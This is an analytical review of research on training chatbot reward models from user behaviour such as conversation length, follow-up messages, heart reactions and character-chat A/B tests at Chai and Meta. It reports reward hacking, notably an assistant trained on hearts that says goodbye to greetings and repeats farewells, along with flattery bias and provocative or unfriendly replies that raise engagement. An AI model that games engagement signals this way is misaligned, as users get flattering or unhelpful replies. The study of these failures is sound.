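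The reward models were versions of GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Each estimated the probability that a reply would get a 1. The app used these scores for best-of-n sampling, with four replies to each message. Choosing from 16 replies instead of four made conversations a further 13.6% longer but required generating four times as many replies. Adding an artificial one-second delay to replies shortened conversations by 3%.

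### The A/B tests at Chai

Most of the tests ran for at least twelve hours and compared mean conversation length with and without a reward model. A reward model trained on 12 million replies with the continuation label raised mean length by 51%, the largest gain, while one trained with the retry label raised it by 21%. Models trained on star ratings raised it by less than 10%, perhaps because 84% of ratings were the maximum four stars and so carried little information. Using ten times as many training replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain, and using a reward model ten times as large added about 5.

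Chai's commercial goal was retention, the share of new users who are still talking to the chatbot on a given day after their first conversation. The company tested retention on groups of at least 10,000 new users and followed them for thirty days. Three of its reward models gave these changes relative to having no reward model:

| What the reward model predicts | Mean conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
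|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

The abstract reports that the method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and that this increased retention by more than 30%. But the reward model with the 30% gain in retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8%, and no single test reached 70%. The 70% figure may combine the 51% gain with the 13.6% gain from choosing among 16 replies, since 1.51 × 1.136 is about 1.72. Both the 70% and 30% figures are relative increases. For example, a 30% gain would take retention from 10% to 13%. The paper does not give the actual rates.

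The labels also rank differently on conversation length than on retention, since predicting continuation lengthened conversations most but improved retention least. The retention gap between the continuation and retry models is about two standard errors, if the stated margins are standard errors, so it is probably real, though one more test could change that conclusion.

### What a long conversation shows

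A long conversation shows that the user was willing to keep typing, which is a reasonable sign of interest in an entertainment app but weak evidence about any particular reply. People also stop because they have to get off the bus, or because they lost interest ten messages earlier. These reasons affect good and bad replies alike, so they mostly average out over millions of conversations. Averaging does not remove effects that come from the reply itself but are unrelated to its quality. For example, users often do not answer a chatbot that says goodnight, and they usually answer one that asks a question.

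Some conversations on the app ended because users who didn't pay could send at most 70 messages a day. A noticeable number stopped at exactly that length. Under the continuation label, the last reply before the limit would count as a failure.

The measure of success has a similar problem. On one day in October 2022, half of the app's conversations had ten or fewer messages, but 1.2% had more than 500. A few very long conversations would dominate an ordinary average, so Irvine and colleagues averaged only conversations of up to 100 messages. If a better reply extends a conversation from 95 messages to 105, that conversation is excluded and the average falls.

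A generator can also keep people talking by provoking them. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) tested several labels on BlenderBot, an earlier chatbot from Meta. For one label, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether the user would reply at all, had the chatbot write 20 candidate replies and kept the highest-scoring one. Crowdworkers liked these replies no better than the chatbot's usual ones. The share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%, and unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. The percentages move in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 replies per version, so chance could explain some of the increase.

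Pang and colleagues got better results from labels that considered what the user wrote. When the classifier predicted a joyful user answer of at least five words, crowdworkers preferred the selected replies by 9.5 percentage points, and the share of controversial replies fell to 8.5%.

### Grading a reply by the next message

Users can also say in their next message what was wrong with a reply. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used such messages to train a general reward model, without asking annotators to choose the better of two replies. They took their data from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between GPT models and people who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs.

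In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no clear view of the previous reply, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. Most satisfied users just move on to their next request. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that missing feedback does not mean dislike, and that the replies with feedback are not a representative sample of all replies because some draw a reaction more readily than others.

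To make the labels, Peng and colleagues prompted gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to read each follow-up message and choose one of five classes: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. The model was instructed to choose neutral unless the evidence was strong, but it was also allowed to settle unclear cases by judging the chatbot's reply itself. A good reply could then count as positive engagement and a poor one as a rejection, so these labels record the model's judgment rather than the user's.

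The team then relabelled neutral messages as positive if they were close in meaning to a positive message within two turns, which added 12,310 positive labels. They checked 20 of these cases and agreed with 90%. They also looked for complaints about replies that had rightly refused a harmful request, and corrected about 572 labels. Finally, they dropped all remaining neutral messages, which left 186,000 labelled replies.

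The 572 corrections make up about 0.3% of the data but had a very large effect. They raised the smaller reward model's accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on benchmark pairs where refusing is the right response, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% on pairs where the helpful answer is right. So the corrections also taught the model to prefer some refusals it should have rejected.

### From four grades to one score

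The four remaining classes became grades, from 1 for rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction. Peng and colleagues fitted two Qwen3 language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using ordinal regression. This method turns a grade into a series of yes-or-no questions: is the grade above 1, above 2, above 3? The loss adds up the binary cross-entropy for the three answers. With $s$ for the grade of response $y$ in context $x$,

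$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(s>k)\log P(s>k\mid x,y) + \mathbb{1}(s\le k)\log\big(1-P(s>k\mid x,y)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the expected grade:

$$r(x,y) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(s>k\mid x,y).$$

Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 to the three questions, for a score of 2.6. The loss is about 0.72 if the user's message earned a 3 and about 3.32 if it earned a 1. Unlike squared error, this loss does not assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, although the final score counts the steps equally.

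On standard benchmarks for reward models, the 8-billion-parameter version had mixed results against eight conventional models trained mostly on preference pairs. It scored 69.7% on the hardest pairs of RM-Bench, which test whether a model can ignore superficial style, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model. On RewardBench it scored 86.0%, lower than seven of the eight conventional models.

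To test calibration, the team used half of a set of benchmark pairs to convert score gaps into probabilities, then checked the probabilities on the other half. The probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, compared with 8.8 for ArmoRM, one of the conventional models. For the half of the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.2, the higher-scoring response was the right one 87% of the time.

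Peng and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict how users receive a reply. They collected 948 held-out replies, labelled each one as well or badly received, and measured how often a randomly chosen well-received reply scored above a badly received one. WildReward did clearly better than the conventional models. This is partly expected, because models trained on pairs have no common scale across requests. The test labels also came from much the same process as the training labels, with two of the researchers removing complaints that reflected only personal taste.

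A reward model could do well on this test just by recognising the kinds of request that usually end in complaints. Comparing two replies to the same request would rule this out, but a log normally contains only the reply the user saw. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026) points out that the user's reaction to that reply can't be used to label a different one.

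The team also used the scores to train a generator, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on 20,000 prompts. The generator wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator on such pairs without a separate reinforcement learning step, then made the best response more likely and the worst less likely. The generator's average across six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM scored the responses. When the pairs came from responses written before training began, the average reached only 58.6.

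### One conversation, labelled both ways

Suppose a user asks for a vegetarian dinner that takes no more than thirty minutes. The chatbot suggests a lentil stew that takes an hour, and the user writes, "I asked for thirty minutes." The chatbot then suggests a chickpea curry that takes twenty-five minutes, and the user writes, "Perfect, thanks." The chatbot wishes them a good meal, and the user leaves. The methods would label the three replies as follows.

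| Method | Stew | Curry | Good wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai: at least one more message | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chai: at least two more messages | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chai: no retry | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| WildReward: grade from 1 to 4 | 2 | 4 | No label |

Chai got its best results with the two-message rule, but in this example the rule labels the two suggestions the wrong way round. The stew suggestion failed, yet it gets a 1 because the user came back to complain. WildReward ranks the suggestions correctly, since it gives a 2 to a reply the user had to correct and a 4 to one the user was thankful for. The retry label is the same for both because the user complained in a message and never pressed the retry button.

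The comparison is a little unfair to Chai, whose users mostly came for entertainment, not to finish a task. But the more people use a chatbot to get something done, the more often a quick end to the conversation means success.

WildReward can miss a good reply when the user's next message doesn't evaluate it. If the user had answered the curry suggestion with "What should I serve with it?", the labeller would probably call the message neutral because it contains no praise or complaint. The curry suggestion would then be left out of the data unless the labeller judged the recipe itself to be good. Chai's one-message rule would correctly count the reply as a success.

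### The dispute over noise

Researchers disagree about whether follow-up messages are reliable enough to train on. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) took requests whose first answer had drawn a complaint and had GPT-4o-mini answer each one twice more, once from the original request alone and once with the first answer and the complaint included. An existing reward model compared the two new answers. In conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a site where people try out chatbots, the answer that used the complaint won only 19% of the time.

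Even when the reward model saw the user's complaint as well as the original request, it scored the answer that used the complaint higher only 48% of the time. A low figure is unsurprising when the model sees only the request, because a user who wants axis labels on a chart may mention them only in the complaint. An answer that adds the labels then looks no better to the model.

Liu and colleagues also trained two small language models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers. Using complaints from WildChat raised Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, it lowered Vicuna's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral's from 51.7 to 31.8. Praise could also mislead, because some users praised a chatbot for going along with an attempt to get round its safety rules. Peng and colleagues had to correct for the opposite problem,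 in which users complained about refusals.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued that the feedback is useful and that the evaluations had failed to detect this. They took answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly in maths and code, and had a language model write four flawed versions of each, adding a different type of error each time, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. They therefore knew what a revision had to fix in each of the 2,000 flawed answers. They then asked two models, one of which had planted the errors, to improve the answers with and without a simulated user's explanation of how to fix the error. They repeated the test on 1,000 real conversations.

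| Model revising the answer | Planted errors fixed: without / with feedback | Real complaints resolved: without / with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% / 95.6% | 70% / 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% / 77.9% | 26% / 53% |

Feedback helped in every case. But when a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the revisions side by side, it usually favoured those made without feedback, except for Qwen's revisions of the planted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked only at cases where the version with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not. Among Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the judge chose the fixed version in 54.6% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those with real ones. The remaining cases include ties as well as those where the judge preferred the faulty version.

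The judge could detect the errors, since it preferred the original answer to the corrupted one at least 96.6% of the time when the two differed by little else. But a full revision changes many things at once, and the judge seems to have given too much weight to improvements in style. It was also less accurate on errors that a similar model could not fix without help, which suggests that language models miss the same problems when revising as when judging.

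The evidence from planted errors is strong, because human checks mostly agreed with the automatic verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the error (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect). For real conversations the kappa was only 0.24, so the 34% figure is uncertain. In those conversations, "resolved" also means that the revision did what the user asked, which favours a model that has read the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues first filtered out about half of the real feedback because it reflected one person's wishes, such as wanting a recipe to be vegan after all, which partly supports the argument that user feedback is noisy.

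They also trained no models. Their argument explains the 48% result well, but it fits the training results less well, because GPT-4 judged both benchmarks and complaints helped on one of them. A bias that grows with task difficulty could account for this, but they did not test that.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained on users' follow-up messages without a reward model. Their method compares the probability the generator gives each word of a reply with and without the user's next message in its input, then trains the generator to make words more likely if the message raised their probability and less likely if it lowered it. With 14,000 conversations selected for containing feedback, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. With randomly chosen conversations,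 it improved less, to 84.5%, and its score on hard maths and coding prompts fell slightly, from 14.0 to 13.4.

IFEval is useful evidence in this dispute because a program checks whether each response followed its instructions, so a language model's stylistic preferences can't affect the result. Training on WildReward's scores also raised the generator's IFEval result, from 78.7% to 82.1%, while training the same generator on ArmoRM's scores raised it to 80.6%. The larger gains that Peng and colleagues report, such as a rise from 55.7 to 63.5 on Arena Hard, were judged by GPT-4o-mini, a prompted judge of the kind that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found unreliable. Unlike Chai, neither Peng's team nor Kleine Buening's tested its generators with live users.

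## Assistant replies scored by heart reactions

People who use Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, can press and hold a reply to mark it with a heart. A heart is a more deliberate sign of approval than another message, but only about one reply in a thousand gets one. Han and colleagues trained a user signal model, P[Love], to predict which replies would get a heart, and then trained new versions of the assistant to score higher on it. In a live test, hearts rose by as much as 28%. The new versions also said goodbye more often, sometimes when the user had just said hello.

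### Choosing a signal by its link to retention

Han and colleagues looked for a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and associated with long-term satisfaction. They say developers often choose a signal based on "vibes" and check it later. To test the association, they used retention, defined as a new user being active between 8 and 14 days after first using the assistant. They fitted a logistic regression relating the odds of retention (the chance that a user was retained divided by the chance that they weren't) to inputs that included the share of replies the user had marked on the first day, the number of prompts sent that day and the number of images requested.

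| Share of first-day replies marked with | Odds of retention for each extra 10 percentage points |
|---|---|
| A heart | × 1.08 |
| A thumbs-up | × 1.05 |
| A thumbs-down | × 0.93 |

For a user with a 40% chance of staying, a ten-point increase in hearts would be associated with a chance of about 42%. All three associations are statistically significant, but the paper gives no margins of error, so the heart's advantage over the thumbs-up could be due to chance.

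The regression doesn't show that hearts, or the replies that receive them, make people stay. Someone who enjoys talking to an AI may both give more hearts and come back more often, whichever version of the assistant they use. Controlling for first-day activity removes only part of this difference between people. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, broadly agreed that such bias is to be expected. The paper cites a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, in which various statistical methods for removing the bias often gave wrong estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign.

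An early signal can also stop predicting retention once a company tries to raise it. One workshop participant described a company that finds a correlation between engagement at 7 days and at 60 days, then sends users a notification every 7 days. But participants from two organisations said that decisions based on such correlations usually matched those based on long-term outcomes, so a biased signal may be good enough for judging ordinary product changes. Training a generator to raise the signal is more likely to break the link, because training searches for whatever raises the signal.

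Even if the association were entirely causal, it would be too weak to matter much here. A 28% rise takes the heart rate from 0.1% to 0.128% of replies, but the odds ratio of 1.08 applies to a rise of ten percentage points. A rise of 0.028 points would increase the odds of retention by about 0.02%. Better replies could please people who never give hearts, so the real benefit might be larger, but the regression provides no evidence of that.

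Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, trained a model to predict 39 behaviours of people who use Ash, a mental health chatbot. They used its predictions to choose among four candidate replies in simulated conversations, and a separate model estimated whether the user would return. Weighting 17 signals by their measured link to returning raised predicted retention by 1.41 percentage points over choosing at random. Rewarding only the user's agreement with the chatbot raised it by 1.47 points, but the simulated users wrote shorter messages, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as a sign of sycophancy. A mix of 26 signals with hand-chosen weights raised it by 1.54 points and shortened messages much less.

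These gaps are small, and both the users and the outcome were simulated. But the team then trained a generator on the hand-weighted mix and tested it on real people, with about 6,700 in each group. The share who returned after seven days was 2.60 percentage points higher than among users of the existing chatbot. So a reward built from short-term behaviour can increase retention, though this result doesn't show that hearts alone would.

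### One million replies, a tenth of them with hearts

Each training example for P[Love] contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the assistant's reply and a label of 1 if the reply had received a heart or 0 if it hadn't. A random sample of a million replies would have contained about a thousand hearts, so Han and colleagues raised the number of positive examples to 100,000, or 10%. If each example was a different reply, collecting 100,000 hearts would take about 100 million replies.

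The team trained P[Love] with binary cross-entropy, starting from Meta's instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Most of the 900,000 zero labels probably reflect missing feedback rather than disapproval.

On 5,000 conversations that took place after the last training example, P[Love] had an AUROC of 0.85, so there is an 85% chance that a randomly chosen reply with a heart scores higher than a randomly chosen reply without one. But as in WildReward's test, the two replies usually come from different conversations, so the model may score well just by recognising an affectionate exchange that is coming to an end. To train a generator, the reward model has to identify the best of several replies to the same message.

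Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model can learn to rank replies from unpaired labels. They took a public Anthropic data set in which people had chosen between two replies, kept one reply at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if people had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples.

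This result is encouraging, but the test was easier than the real task, where the context strongly predicts whether a reply gets a heart. The researchers kept preferred and rejected replies equally often, so the context did not help predict the label, and the reward model had to learn from the replies themselves.

### What a score of 0.5 means

Raising the share of hearts in the training data also inflates the predicted probabilities. In normal use, the odds of a heart are 0.001/0.999, or about 0.001. In the training set they are 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111, which is 111 times as high.

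If the team sampled at random from the replies with hearts and from those without, the odds rose by the same factor for every kind of reply. With $p$ for the true chance of a heart and $p'$ for the reward model's score,

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = 111\,\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{p'}{p' + 111(1-p')}.$$

A score of 0.5 therefore means a chance of $0.5/(0.5+55.5)$, or about 0.9%. A score of 0.1 means 0.1%, the average rate in normal use, and a score of 0.9 means about 7.5%. Haupt derives the same correction in an online note, but writes the factor as its inverse. The correction requires the true share of positives, which the training set no longer reflects. The Zelig statistics package, documented by IQSS, a social science institute at Harvard, corrects for the altered sampling only if the analyst supplies this share.

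A single factor is not enough if the developer chose the negative examples for a particular property, such as being hard to classify. *Regularized Adversarial Sampling and Deep Time-aware Attention for Click-Through Rate Prediction (2019)* describes an advertising system that selects negatives this way. This improved the ranking of advertisements but made the predicted click rates wrong, which matters when an advertiser's bid depends on the expected number of clicks. The system corrects the rates by sorting examples into narrow score bands and estimating the click rate in each band, taking the real share of clicks into account.

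The correction doesn't change the ranking of replies to a single message, because a higher score always means a higher chance of a heart. But it can change a comparison of averages. Suppose one generator's replies score 0.5 on every prompt, while another's score 0.1 on half the prompts and 0.9 on the rest. Both average 0.5, but the expected heart rate is 0.9% for the first and 3.8% for the second.

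Han and colleagues describe no such correction, and their baseline assistant's average score is 0.0221, about 22 times the actual rate of heart reactions, so they probably used the inflated scores directly. They also say the calibration curves look reasonable, but curves checked on data with the same 10% share of hearts would look reasonable even without a correction.

### Predicting hearts for a new version

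The correlation of 0.95 between average P[Love] scores and changes in hearts came from only ten versions of the assistant. A standard 95% interval for it runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, and even 0.80 would make the score useful for deciding which versions to test. But the interval assumes that the points are independent and roughly normally distributed. With only ten points, one or two unusual versions can also strongly affect the correlation.

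The correlation also doesn't show whether the predicted changes were the right size, since it would still be 0.95 if every one were twice the real change. Han and colleagues removed the numbers from their plot, so the plot doesn't show the size either. They caution that retention and other long-term outcomes can be much harder to predict. They recommend combining P[Love] with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety when deciding whether to release a version, because P[Love] alone mainly measures positive tone.

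### The live test with three versions

To see what happens when training optimizes for the score, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight on P[Love]. Training used the highest-scoring of four replies to each prompt, with a KL penalty. They then randomly assigned users to the three versions.

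| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts. At a base rate of 0.1%, the baseline would receive about 1,000 hearts per million replies, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The average P[Love] scores rose by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the actual heart rates did. Both predicted increases fall within the paper's 95% intervals for the actual increases, so the score still predicted hearts fairly well after the models had been trained to raise it.

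Helpfulness scores fell by 0.07 points for the moderate version and 0.25 points for the aggressive one. These differences are easier to interpret than the 4% and 16% drops that Han and colleagues report, because percentages mean little for scores fitted to pairwise comparisons. With a gap of 0.25 points, the helpfulness model predicts that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for a gap of 0.07. The loss was therefore noticeable for the aggressive version but small for the moderate one.

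The paper's significance test treats each prompt as an independent trial, although Meta randomised users, who can send many prompts each. Someone who likes giving hearts may give several, so a million prompts contain less information than a million separate people would. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give a formula for the simple case in which every user sends $m$ prompts. The variance of the average is larger than the independent calculation implies by a factor of

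$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes for the same user. With ten prompts per user and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 1.18.

That would make the 9.7% increase no longer significant at the usual 5% level, because its reported p-value of 0.034 would rise above 0.05 if the variance grew by a factor of more than about 1.17. The 28% increase would stay significant until the variance grew by a factor of about 9. With ten prompts per user, this would require a correlation of almost 0.9, so the larger increase is probably real. Deng and colleagues warn that the simple formula rarely fits real data, because some people use a product much more than others, and they recommend a method that allows for unequal use.

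Hearts per prompt can also rise because conversations get shorter. Suppose someone gives one heart at the end of a ten-message conversation, for a rate of 10%. If the assistant says goodbye two messages earlier and the person still gives one heart, the rate is 12.5%, a 25% increase with no extra hearts. Shorter conversations could therefore account for part of the measured gain, and Han and colleagues don't report conversation length or hearts per user.

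They also report no result for retention, the outcome they used to justify choosing the heart. Sigerson and colleagues say that an early measurement of a long-term outcome is often hard to improve on as a predictor of that outcome. For retention, Meta could have counted how many people in each group returned in the second week.

### How the assistant learned to say goodbye

In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. A natural explanation is that people often give a heart as they leave, which is also when the assistant says "bye". Training a classifier to predict hearts doesn't teach it to distinguish these hearts from hearts given for the reply itself, and many of the replies that P[Love] scored highest were warm farewells.

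During training, the generator could write the farewell whether or not the person was leaving. In one example, a user greets the assistant, which replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, the user types gibberish and the aggressive version says "bye" turn after turn. Han and colleagues found this repetition most often when a prompt was unclear or had no clear instruction.

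Both trained versions also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. In one sample conversation, a user says their day is going badly. The baseline's reply offers to listen and ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The reply with the higher P[Love] score also offers to listen, but ends with reassurance and a list of resources. People tend to give hearts when they are finishing a conversation, which biases the score against questions that invite them to continue. Chai's continuation label had the opposite bias.

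Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because the moderate one did not repeat its goodbyes. But the share of replies with "bye" nearly tripled in the moderate version, and the example of a greeting answered with a farewell comes from a comparison of that version with the baseline. The lower weight seems to have made the problem less obvious without removing it.

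The word "bye" probably explains little of the 28% increase in hearts. The aggressive version used it in about 2 more replies per hundred than the baseline. If each of those replies became twice as likely to get a heart, the heart rate would rise by about 2%. Most of the increase must have come from something else, such as shorter conversations or a change in tone. Han and colleagues found that replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and that hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

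Reply length was not a cause. The team had found before training that P[Love] scores correlated only weakly with length (0.10), and average length changed by no more than 2% after training. They checked length because it was a known problem. A similar check on farewells would have shown the bias before training, but someone had to think of it first. In later work at Meta, Nie and colleagues judged user signal models unsuitable for direct optimisation and likened this bias towards endings to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem.

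### Refusals, facts and a possible constraint

People rarely give hearts to refusals, so P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to correct ones. Han and colleagues tried using a small safety classifier to filter out examples that could teach this, but it helped only slightly. They kept the data largely unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward to protect appropriate refusals.

That protection was incomplete. Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point in both trained versions, while unnecessary refusals fell from 14.9% to 13.8% in the moderate version and 14.6% in the aggressive one. One would expect this pattern from a reward that discourages refusing in general, but the paper doesn't give the number of test prompts, so the changes could be partly noise. WildReward's corrected labels gave its reward model examples of refusals that deserved a good score, which filtering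 alone can't provide.

P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing accurate replies from inaccurate ones. People do give hearts to factual answers they believe are correct, but someone who asks a question often can't tell whether the answer is right, so a confident, friendly reply that is wrong may get as many hearts as a correct one. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was likely to be useful only for improving tone or style.

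To control the farewells, they propose rewarding a high P[Love] score only when the helpfulness score is also high. With $r_{\text{love}}$ and $r_{\text{help}}$ for the two scores and $c$ for a minimum level of helpfulness, the generator would be trained to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_{\text{love}}(x,y)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad r_{\text{help}}(x,y)\ge c.$$

This test should rule out a farewell in answer to "hello" but could allow one to someone who is leaving. In the original training, each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness reward could keep the generator helpful on its own prompts without ever scoring the replies that P[Love] was encouraging. Under the proposed constraint, both models would score the same reply.

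Han and colleagues did not test the idea. Choosing $c$ is difficult because the helpfulness model is fitted to pairs of replies, so its scores have no common scale across prompts. A safer rule might reject any reply that scores much lower than the starting model's reply to the same prompt. Either rule would work only if the helpfulness model gives low scores to replies with an unwanted goodbye.

At Ash, Zhu and colleagues tried giving negative weights to unwanted behaviour, including complaints and signs that the user was disengaging. When they used the combined score to pick the best of eight replies, simulated users disengaged less often. But when they trained generators on the same preferences, disengagement rose by 0.47 to 4.90 percentage points under all five training methods that kept the generator close to its starting model.

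## Character chat scored by annotators and by user behaviour

People can create, share and chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Training on heart reactions had made Meta's general assistant say goodbye too often. For the characters, Nie and colleagues gave user behaviour a smaller role and based the main reward on trained annotators' comparisons of replies. They describe fifteen versions of the language model behind the characters, dated from March 2024 to March 2025. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024. They ran a seven-day A/B test of each of the other eight against the model then in use, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

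The team wanted to raise two measures. Engagement breadth is the share of days in the test on which a person used the characters, averaged over everyone in the group. Engagement depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used the characters at all. With $S_i$ for person $i$'s total use,

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of people with } S_i>0}.$$

Both measures describe a week of user behaviour, so neither can score a single reply during training. The reward models had to provide a proxy score for each reply.

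### Why annotators supply the main reward

Annotators read a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and choose the more engaging one. The conversation comes from a log in static comparisons, while in interactive comparisons annotators chat with the character themselves and compare two replies at every turn. They also flag stock phrases and refusals of harmless requests, and rewrite poor replies. In separate sessions, they mildly challenge a character to see whether it keeps to its description. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions, as counted by a prompted judge, fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

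Nie and colleagues made the annotators' choices the main reward because behavioural data stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, while they could control what the annotators compared. They removed pairs in which the replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model could not use those features as a shortcut. They also limited any one character to 3% of the conversations. The drawback is that an annotator paid to judge a romantic role-play may want something quite different from the user who started it.

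The team trains both a pointwise and a pairwise model on the comparisons. It uses the pointwise scores for reinforcement learning and calculates win rates with both models when it evaluates a new generator. If a generator trained on the pointwise scores exploits errors that the pairwise model doesn't share, the two win rates should diverge. But both models start from the same Llama weights and learn from the same kind of comparisons, so they probably share many errors.

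### Five signals from users

The team also trained user signal models on five behaviours, mostly with a smaller Llama model of 8 billion parameters.

| Behaviour after a reply | What the team hoped it would indicate |
|---|---|
| The user continues within ten minutes | An engaging reply |
| The user reacts with a heart | A reply that moved the user |
| The user reacts with a thumbs-up | A helpful or accurate reply |
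| The user reacts with a thumbs-down | A poor or inaccurate reply |
| The user writes feedback | Something to improve |

Only the models that predict whether a user will continue the chat or give a thumbs-up were reliable enough to keep. In a small study, their rankings of the generators mostly matched those of the annotators' preference model. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that made signal models unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

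Delayed feedback is one problem with labels taken from user behaviour. Suppose a user asks a travel-guide character to plan a weekend, and the character asks whether they prefer the coast or the mountains. The user answers, receives a plan and gives it a thumbs-up. Only the plan counts as a success, although it depended on the question. A model trained on such labels favours long answers over clarifying questions.

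The heart reactions had already shown the problem of ending bias. For example, a user who is ending a chat gives a thumbs-up to a compliment, and the signal model learns to favour flattery.

The ratio of positive to negative labels also varies between uses. Suppose replies to picture requests get nine thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, while romantic role-play replies get two. If each use had the same number of labels, a model that scored every picture reply 0.9 and every role-play reply 0.67 would have an AUROC of about 0.67. That is clearly better than chance, although the model could not rank replies within either use.

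Finally, signal models can credit a reply for what came before it. If a user laughs at a character's joke and the character then says only "OK", the model may score "OK" highly because the user was already happy.

The last two biases mostly cancel out when a system compares several replies to the same message, but they can still make a signal model look more accurate than it is, as with the heart reactions. A preference for flattery or against questions doesn't cancel out, because one reply may flatter the user while another asks a question, and reinforcement learning can exploit that difference directly.

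The team therefore used the two remaining signal models only as extra scores in rejection sampling, to help choose replies for the training data. For each message, the system picks a suitable generator from a pool to write the candidates. The pool includes models with 405 billion parameters, although for efficiency Meta runs only 70-billion-parameter models in the product. The team rebuilds this data set for every new version. A biased signal model does less harm here because it can only help choose among replies that a generator has already written. The harm could still build up over many versions, since each new generator learns from the replies selected for it.

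### How quickly the reward models aged

Between September and December 2024, the team added four batches of comparisons to its training data and retrained the pointwise model after each one. The September model ranked 72.5% of the static comparisons in its own newest batch correctly, but only 56% to 58% in the three later batches. On interactive comparisons, its accuracy fell from 61% to between 50% and 51%, which is about chance. Each of the next two models did much worse on the batch that followed its own.

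| Training data up to | Static: newest batch / next batch | Interactive: newest batch / next batch |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% / 57.2% | 60.8% / 50.3% |
| 18 October | 72.1% / 55.7% | 64.4% / 51.0% |
| 18 November | 72.5% / 61.9% | 62.8% / 54.6% |
| 29 December | 74.2% / – | 66.9% / – |

The most likely cause of the decline is the change of generator. Meta released a new version between each batch and the next, so the later comparisons probably included kinds of replies that were not in the older reward model's training data. A change in the annotators' taste is less likely, because the December model was as accurate on the September comparisons as the September model had been. If annotators had reversed their standards, training on newer choices should have lowered accuracy on the old ones. The paper doesn't explain how the team separated training and test pairs within a batch.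 If pairs from the same conversation were in both sets, the accuracy on the newest batch is somewhat inflated and the real decline is smaller.

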